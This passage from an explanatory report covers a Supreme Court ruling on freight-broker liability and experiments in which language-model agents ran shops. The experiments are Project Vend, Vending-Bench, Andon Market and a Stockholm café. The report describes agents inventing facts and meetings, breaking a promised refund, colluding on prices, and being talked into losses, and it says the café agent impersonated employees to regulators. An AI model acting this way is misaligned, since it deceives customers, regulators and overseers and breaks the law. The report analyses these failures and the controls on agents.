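Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed with the opinion but thought the case was closer than the opinion suggested. He found the difference between the two journeys "exactly backward", since states would normally have more say over transport within their borders. He also noted that the act requires carriers, but not brokers, to have liability insurance, which suggests that Congress did not expect people to sue brokers over crashes.

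Kavanaugh sided with Montgomery because Congress had deregulated the economics of trucking, not its safety. Federal rules require brokers to use a registered carrier but otherwise set no safety standard for the choice, so without state law almost nothing would govern it. He cited about 5,000 deaths and 114,000 injuries in truck accidents in 2022, and reasoned that brokers who may have to pay for ignoring a bad safety record will have a strong incentive to avoid unsafe carriers. He accepted that this liability would cost money. Higher insurance and legal bills could eventually "cascade through the economy" to consumers, according to AJC's *Supreme Court says man who lost leg can sue major logistics company* (2026).

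The Court decided only that Montgomery could sue, and did not find C.H. Robinson negligent. The lower court had dismissed his claim on the pleadings, the written statements at the start of a case, so nobody had yet tested the evidence. The Teamsters (2026), the main American truck drivers' union, said the decision "will hold Amazon" accountable, which goes further than the ruling. Someone suing Amazon on this ground would still have to prove that it chose a contractor carelessly and that this led to the crash.

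The decision may also apply to companies that neither own trucks nor choose carriers. In 2025 a California court used the same federal act to dismiss a claim over a fatal crash by an exhausted driver who was taking produce to Walmart. The family had accused the farm of sending him out despite knowing he was tired, and Walmart of imposing contract terms that encouraged reckless driving. Ehrlich, who writes for plaintiffs' lawyers, argues that such claims can now go ahead because they too concern the truck on the road. If he is right, a company whose software sets delivery windows that a driver can meet only by speeding might have to defend that schedule in court, though the Supreme Court did not rule on this question.

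### When software picks the carrier

The duty of ordinary care applies however a broker chooses a carrier, so a broker that lets software match loads to carriers has to build that care into the software. *Montgomery* itself was not about AI.

Much of the information is public. The FMCSA publishes carriers' safety ratings, crashes and inspection results for free, including how often inspectors have ordered a carrier's trucks or drivers off the road. A broker may also have private evidence from its own shipments. If its tracking data show that a truck with one driver covered 900 miles in a 14-hour shift, the driver either broke the 11-hour limit on driving or averaged about 82 mph. A broker that collects this data to tell customers when their goods will arrive could also use it to spot dangerous driving.

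A broker may not know other facts, such as which driver a carrier will send or how well that driver slept. Kavanaugh acknowledged that brokers cannot always compare carriers' safety objectively, so a crash does not prove that the broker chose the carrier carelessly.

An opinion piece in FreightWaves warns against checking only whether a carrier has a valid registration and insurance and is not rated "unsatisfactory", the worst rating. Caribe, which was rated conditional, would have passed the rating test. A rule that also rejected conditional ratings would have caught Caribe, but it would make other mistakes. The four carriers in this table are invented, and all are registered and insured.

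| Carrier's record | Reject only "unsatisfactory" | Also reject "conditional" | What a reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, for high crash rate and excessive hours | passes | fails | Too dangerous to use |
| Conditional, for poor paperwork that it has since corrected | passes | fails | Probably safe |
| No rating, three months old, never inspected | passes | passes | Same address and trucks as a carrier that closed after several crashes |
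| Satisfactory six years ago, three serious crashes this year | passes | passes | The rating is out of date |

The third is a chameleon carrier, the industry's term for a firm that reopens under a new name to escape its record. Software can be better than people at finding these firms because it can compare the addresses and vehicle numbers of thousands of companies. A person is better placed to telephone the second carrier and ask what it has corrected. The opinion piece recommends that software raise alarms and a trained person decide the doubtful cases. This seems sensible, provided that the reviewer has enough time, and few enough alarms, to take each one seriously.

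Even a good safety rule leaves a problem if the software then picks the cheapest carrier that passes, because it maximizes the broker's margin and ignores any difference in safety among those carriers. Suppose carriers A and B both pass. A charges $1,800 for a load and has a crash that causes $10 million of harm once in every 50,000 loads. B charges $1,900 and has such a crash once in every 200,000 loads. The expected harm is $200 a load for A and $50 for B, which brings the total cost to $2,000 for A and $1,950 for B. B is the better choice, but software that compares only prices will pick A.

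*Montgomery* gives brokers a financial reason to count some of that harm, but it may not be enough. If the broker expects to pay for half of the harm its carriers cause, A's extra risk costs the broker $75 a load, less than the $100 it saves. In practice, a broker would pay only if a jury found it careless, and nobody can estimate crash rates this precisely for a small carrier with few trips on record. The broker could give safety more weight in the objective than its own legal costs would justify, or refuse any carrier whose record is much worse than the average.

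### Records that would show ordinary care

The Supreme Court did not define ordinary care, so juries will have to apply it case by case. Kavanaugh wrote in his opinion that brokers should be able to defend themselves if they acted reasonably and used reputable carriers. Montgomery's lawyer had told the justices that a broker would have no problem if it asked "the hard questions of the carrier".

A broker will find it easier to prove that it chose a carrier carefully if it can reconstruct the decision years later. For each load, it would need the carrier's safety data as they stood on the day of the decision, the version of the software's rules in use, any warnings and the reasons for going ahead despite them. A note that a reviewer called the carrier, asked about its crashes and checked the answer against inspection reports would be good evidence of care, but the broker's case would be weaker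 if the record showed that someone clicked "approve" four seconds after a warning.

A carrier that passes the first check in January may have a conditional safety rating by June, so the software should check again before offering it each load. Staff may be tempted to override a rejection when a customer is waiting and no other truck is available. People in this report's other cases often needed more power to override the software, but here an override could put an unsafe truck on the road. The broker should therefore require a reason and a second person's agreement for each override.

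Rob Carpenter, a trucking consultant and expert witness who wrote the first FreightWaves article, advises brokers to keep such records and warns that having no vetting process can itself be evidence against them. He earns part of his living from these disputes, but the advice is sound. Records can also hurt the company that keeps them, as Amazon's alerts did in South Carolina. Ignorance would still be a poor defence for brokers who avoid checking carriers for that reason, because the legal test covers what a broker should have known as well as what it knew, and anyone can look up a carrier's federal rating.

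Even with better records, an injured person may not get paid. Brokers must post a $75,000 bond, but it protects carriers and customers whom a broker fails to pay, not people hurt in crashes. Carpenter writes that very few brokers have enough insurance to cover a catastrophic injury. A company the size of C.H. Robinson could presumably pay a large award, but a small broker might go bankrupt before paying it.

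### C.H. Robinson since the ruling

C.H. Robinson's chief legal officer, Dorothy Capers, welcomed the clarity of the decision but said it raised a new question because it did not define reasonable care. She stressed that liability is not automatic. In Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Sees Clarity in Montgomery Decision*, she said that the company's standards had already exceeded legal requirements and that it had added safety measures within a week. The company checks a carrier's registration, federal safety rating and insurance, does an internal safety analysis, and rechecks carriers regularly. These are the right things to check, but the list does not show whether a conditional rating now disqualifies a carrier or when a person reviews the result.

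C.H. Robinson has also been promoting its AI agents, which answer requests for quotes, schedule appointments and track loads. The opinion piece in FreightWaves asks whether the company uses the same technology to choose safe carriers, and argues that a jury will want to know if it does not. The question is fair, but the piece offers no evidence that the agents choose carriers or that the company's vetting is weak. Michael Leizerman, one of Montgomery's lawyers, told its author that AI could make roads safer by exposing chameleon carriers, or more dangerous by approving carriers faster without a proper check.

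The Supreme Court formally returned the case to the Seventh Circuit in June 2026 (*Shawn Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al*, 2026). No later ruling appears to have been reported. Montgomery still has to prove that a careful broker would not have hired Caribe, and that the faults behind its rating contributed to the crash. If the regulator had marked Caribe down for tired or unqualified drivers and Varela-Mojena was one of them, the connection would be strong. If the faults were mainly in maintenance and his truck was in good condition, C.H. Robinson could argue that a carrier with a perfect rating might have had the same accident.

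## Language-model agents that buy and sell stock

C.H. Robinson's agents answer requests for quotes, but other language-model agents have run whole shops, deciding what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. The best-documented examples are from experiments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests agents. Both companies describe what went wrong frankly in their reports, although both benefit from the publicity and Andon Labs now offers its own software for running businesses.

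### An office shop in San Francisco

For about a month in early 2025, a Claude model ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, change prices, keep notes, and chat with customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent's instructions omitted this.

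Target Canada's software used formulas to decide when to send more stock. This agent had plain-English instructions to make a profit, avoid bankruptcy and not order much more than its storage space could hold, which was about 30 of each product. An optimiser could treat that limit as a constraint, but a language model can order too much even with the limit in its instructions.

The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and reordered stock that was running low, but it priced its goods badly. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent promised only to keep the request in mind. Tungsten cubes began as a joke among the staff and became a craze, and the agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop's largest loss came from buying many of the cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

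Customers also talked the agent into discounts. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up 99 percent of its customers. The agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. If a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, a 25 percent discount cuts the price to $2.25, and the shop loses 15 cents on almost every sale.

The agent invented facts in some of its messages. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Andon Labs' staff handled the orders and could presumably have refused the bad ones, but the experiment was meant to show what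 the agent would do.

### A second agent as chief executive

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months that followed. Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and gave the agent customer records, a web browser and a display of what it had paid for each item. The agent could also collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase.

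The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting them, but it changed the models, tools and instructions without testing each change separately. It also reports that employees had begun to tire of haggling, which would have helped the shop even without those changes.

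Anthropic had hoped that a second agent, acting as chief executive, would impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the second agent approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also lost the shop revenue. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive. Because both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, the second was a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

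Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. One employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered in January, and the chief executive agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them about the law. After a report of shoplifting, the shop agent offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, somebody convinced the shop agent, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one employee's suggestion. The shop agent then announced that this employee had become the real chief executive, and Anthropic had to reverse this.

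The first test outside Anthropic was in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters tried to get goods for nothing. The shop started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that it gave the console away and lost more than $1,000, although the Journal's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. The trial does not show how an agent would do with ordinary customers, since few shops have so many customers trying to exploit them. But a public shop cannot choose its customers, and one persistent person may be enough to cause a large loss.

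*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) reports that the company had published a third experiment, a marketplace, by April 2026.

### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs had already tested agents in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated business that began with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate one vending machine. The agent found suppliers by web search and ordered from them by email, and another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. A formula calculated sales, which fell when prices were too high and varied with the weather and the day of the week. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

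| Player | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

These models are long out of date, but their failures are still instructive. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so it could not restock the machine. It then declared the business closed, found that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, which suggests that running out of memory was not the cause.

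Even in the most successful run, the agent mistakenly bought more goods when the machine ran low instead of using those already in storage. The scoring hid much of the cost, because unsold drinks counted toward the agent's worth at their purchase price. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than it started with.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, scores agents only on their bank balance at the end of a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591.

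In a version called Arena, several agents run competing machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance there in August 2026, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much the models had improved since Opus 4.6, because a rival's prices affect how much an agent can earn. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending test, objects more broadly that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

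### Broken promises and price fixing

Claude Opus 4.6 gained part of its lead by breaking promises. It agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired chocolate bar but never paid, explaining that "every dollar matters". In Arena, it agreed with a competitor on a price for bottled water. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol emailed its rivals to propose a minimum price and soon undercut it.

These were simulations, so no real customer overpaid. In a real market, an agreement between competitors to fix prices can be a crime. The agents were also following their instructions, which told them to do whatever it took to have as much money as possible at the end of the year. The instructions didn't require them to be honest or obey the law, and the models optimized for money much as the routing software in Louisville optimized for fewer buses. A reasonable next test would repeat the simulation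 with an instruction to obey competition law and pay refunds, and measure how much less profit each model made.

That test would still not show whether agents behave the same way with real customers. In the office shop, the agents gave away too much, which Anthropic blames on training that makes its models eager to please. Later models may bargain harder, or the instructions may matter more than the model. A shop owner would have reason to worry about both excessive generosity and hard bargaining.

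### How small changes in sales become large orders

A vending agent sells directly to customers. In a longer supply chain, each business sees only the orders from the next one, and small changes in sales can turn into much larger changes in orders (the bullwhip effect).

In a simple example, customers buy 100 cases a week and every business keeps one week's orders in stock. Sales then rise to 110 and stay there. The shop orders 110 to replace what it sold and 10 more to raise its stock, or 120 in all. The wholesaler sees its orders rise by 20, so it orders 120 + 20 = 140. A week later the shop's stock is high enough, so its order drops to 110, and every business above it cuts back. If deliveries are immediate, the orders look like this:

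| | Before | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 260 | 0 |

Nobody in this example made an arithmetic mistake. If all four based their spare stock on customer demand of 110 cases instead of the orders they received, the factory would make 150 cases in the first week, not 260. Longer delivery times make the swings worse, because people tend to order again before the first order arrives.

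In the beer game, a teaching exercise for business students, four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. They pay for every case in stock and pay more for every case they owe, and deliveries take several weeks. In 1989 John Sterman, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that teams' costs averaged about ten times what a simple ordering rule could achieve with well-chosen parameters. Players gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. The vending agent that bought new stock while its storage was full made a related mistake.

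In December 2025, David Simchi-Levi, also of MIT, and his colleagues reported in Harvard Business Review that language models playing all four parts in the game could run the chain more cheaply than teams of students, though the results depended on the model and its instructions. Given Sterman's findings, beating students is a low standard. A company deciding whether to use an agent would learn more by comparing it with a good ordering rule, which costs almost nothing to run and gives the same order for the same inputs.

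### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which uses a Claude model. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a company card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two shop workers. The founders also helped with the permits, and SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that they did not expect to make money.

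The agent kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) found the shop charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25.

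After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, and a little over $60,000 of the budget remained, which implies that it had spent about $60,000. Rent came to $37,500 and the AI model cost about $20,000, leaving only $2,500 for stock, fittings and wages. One clerk working 40 hours a week at $23 an hour would have cost about $20,000, so the budget can't have covered everything, and the true loss was probably well over $40,000. Andon Labs employs and pays the staff, which may explain part of the gap.

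The figures are also a poor measure of how well the agent buys stock. Sales averaged $4,000 a month, which would not have covered the rent even if the goods had been free, and the founders chose to sign the lease. New boutiques run by people often lose money too, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop for comparison.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini, also opened in April. In its first week the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026) reports that the baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The main problem was that the agent lacked facts about the kitchen that anyone standing in it could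 see, rather than the quantities it ordered, so a reorder formula would not have prevented these purchases.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts the café's income in its first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700. The headline overstates the result, since income isn't profit. An Associated Press report carried by The Durango Herald gave sales since the opening as more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money spent had gone on one-off setup costs. More seriously, PYMNTS also reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

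### Who made the decisions?

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says these businesses have no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). An SFGATE reporter who visited the boutique in September concluded that people still had to rubber-stamp everything. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes both accounts.

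Readers of an online forum asked for logs that separated human decisions from the agent's, and got a post written in the agent's voice. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* claims that the agent makes most decisions without human input, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure of its strategy. This is weak evidence, because an agent's description of its own work can be wrong and can't replace a log. In 2025, the office agent's notes recorded a meeting that never happened. A useful log would come from systems the agent cannot edit, such as the bank, the email server and the supplier's invoices, and would record who approved each order.

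People made some of the decisions. When the agent recommended dismissing a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

### Spending limits and approvals

In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the platform it uses for its own shops. The company says people can use it to hand a business to agents with access to email, telephone, banking and a web browser. It calls Pion a research preview and has a waiting list, so the platform is still some way from ordinary commercial use. C.H. Robinson's agents have narrower tasks and so less scope to make odd purchases, but a quote can still commit the company to a price.

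The experiments placed different limits on their agents. Anthropic did not give its agent a means of payment, so the agent could not complete a purchase by itself, however persuasive a customer was. The boutique's $100,000 budget capped the total loss but did not limit the number of small mistakes. The weakest control was requiring the chief executive agent to approve financial decisions, because that agent was open to the same persuasion.

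A common safeguard is to require a person's approval for orders above a certain amount. If the threshold is $500, an agent could still spend $16,000 on candles without approval by placing 40 separate orders of $400 each. A limit on each product's monthly total would catch this, as would a rule that blocks new orders while the shop holds several months' supply. The software that places the orders should enforce these limits, because a model may not follow limits that exist only in its instructions.

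Requiring a manager to approve every order is safer if the manager has time to check each one. A manager who sees two orders a day can question a purchase such as the toilet-seat covers, but one who sees two hundred is likely to develop the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

No court, regulator or auditor appears to have documented an expensive mistake by a language-model agent in ordinary purchasing or freight. The Wall Street Journal's trial comes closest to independent evidence, but its reporters were trying to break the system. The lack of documented cases may mean that companies tightly restrict their agents, or that they absorb the losses quietly, as they would if an employee ordered too much stock.

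### Who is bound by an agent's order

In the United States, a company usually cannot get out of a foolish deal its agent made by arguing that no person agreed to it, because the law treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. It provides that two such agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or of the terms they reached.

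The act gives some relief for mistakes, but mainly to people dealing with someone else's software. If a customer types 100 instead of 10 and the system offers no chance to correct it, the customer can cancel by acting promptly and returning the goods. A company whose own agent orders 100 instead of 10 has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is more likely to help if the supplier knew or should have known that something was wrong. A company can also usually cancel a contract that the other side obtained by lying, which might have helped the newsroom shop.

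An internal spending limit may not protect the company either. If a supplier cannot know that the agent needed approval for orders above $500, it can reasonably expect payment for an order of $800. Companies that use agents should therefore tell their suppliers about such limits, or agree with them that large orders are valid only once a named person confirms them.

The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Like the American act, it does not let anyone deny a contract solely because no person reviewed the system's actions. It attributes those actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

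It also addresses surprising behaviour more directly. The other party may not rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A supplier that receives an order for 1,000 toilet-seat covers from a small shop has no particular reason to be suspicious, since they come in large packs. If the same shop ordered a million, the supplier should probably call the shop before sending them.

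*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned incorrect advice from an airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

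The decision does not bind other courts, and it rested on negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on) rather than contract. Its reasoning would still apply to an agent that tells customers to pay into an account that does not exist. A customer who followed that instruction would have a good claim against the shop, and the shop could not avoid liability by blaming its software.

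The shop could try to recover its loss from the agent's supplier, but several companies may share responsibility. One may have made the model, another turned it into an agent, and a third given it a bank account. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that with agents, these companies know even less about each other's part in the system. At the San Francisco boutique, Andon Labs both built the agent and ran the business, so Anthropic was the only company it could try to recover losses from. A shopkeeper who rents an agent through Pion would be one step further from the model's maker, and would have to rely on the contract with Andon Labs to settle who pays for unwanted stock such as the candles.
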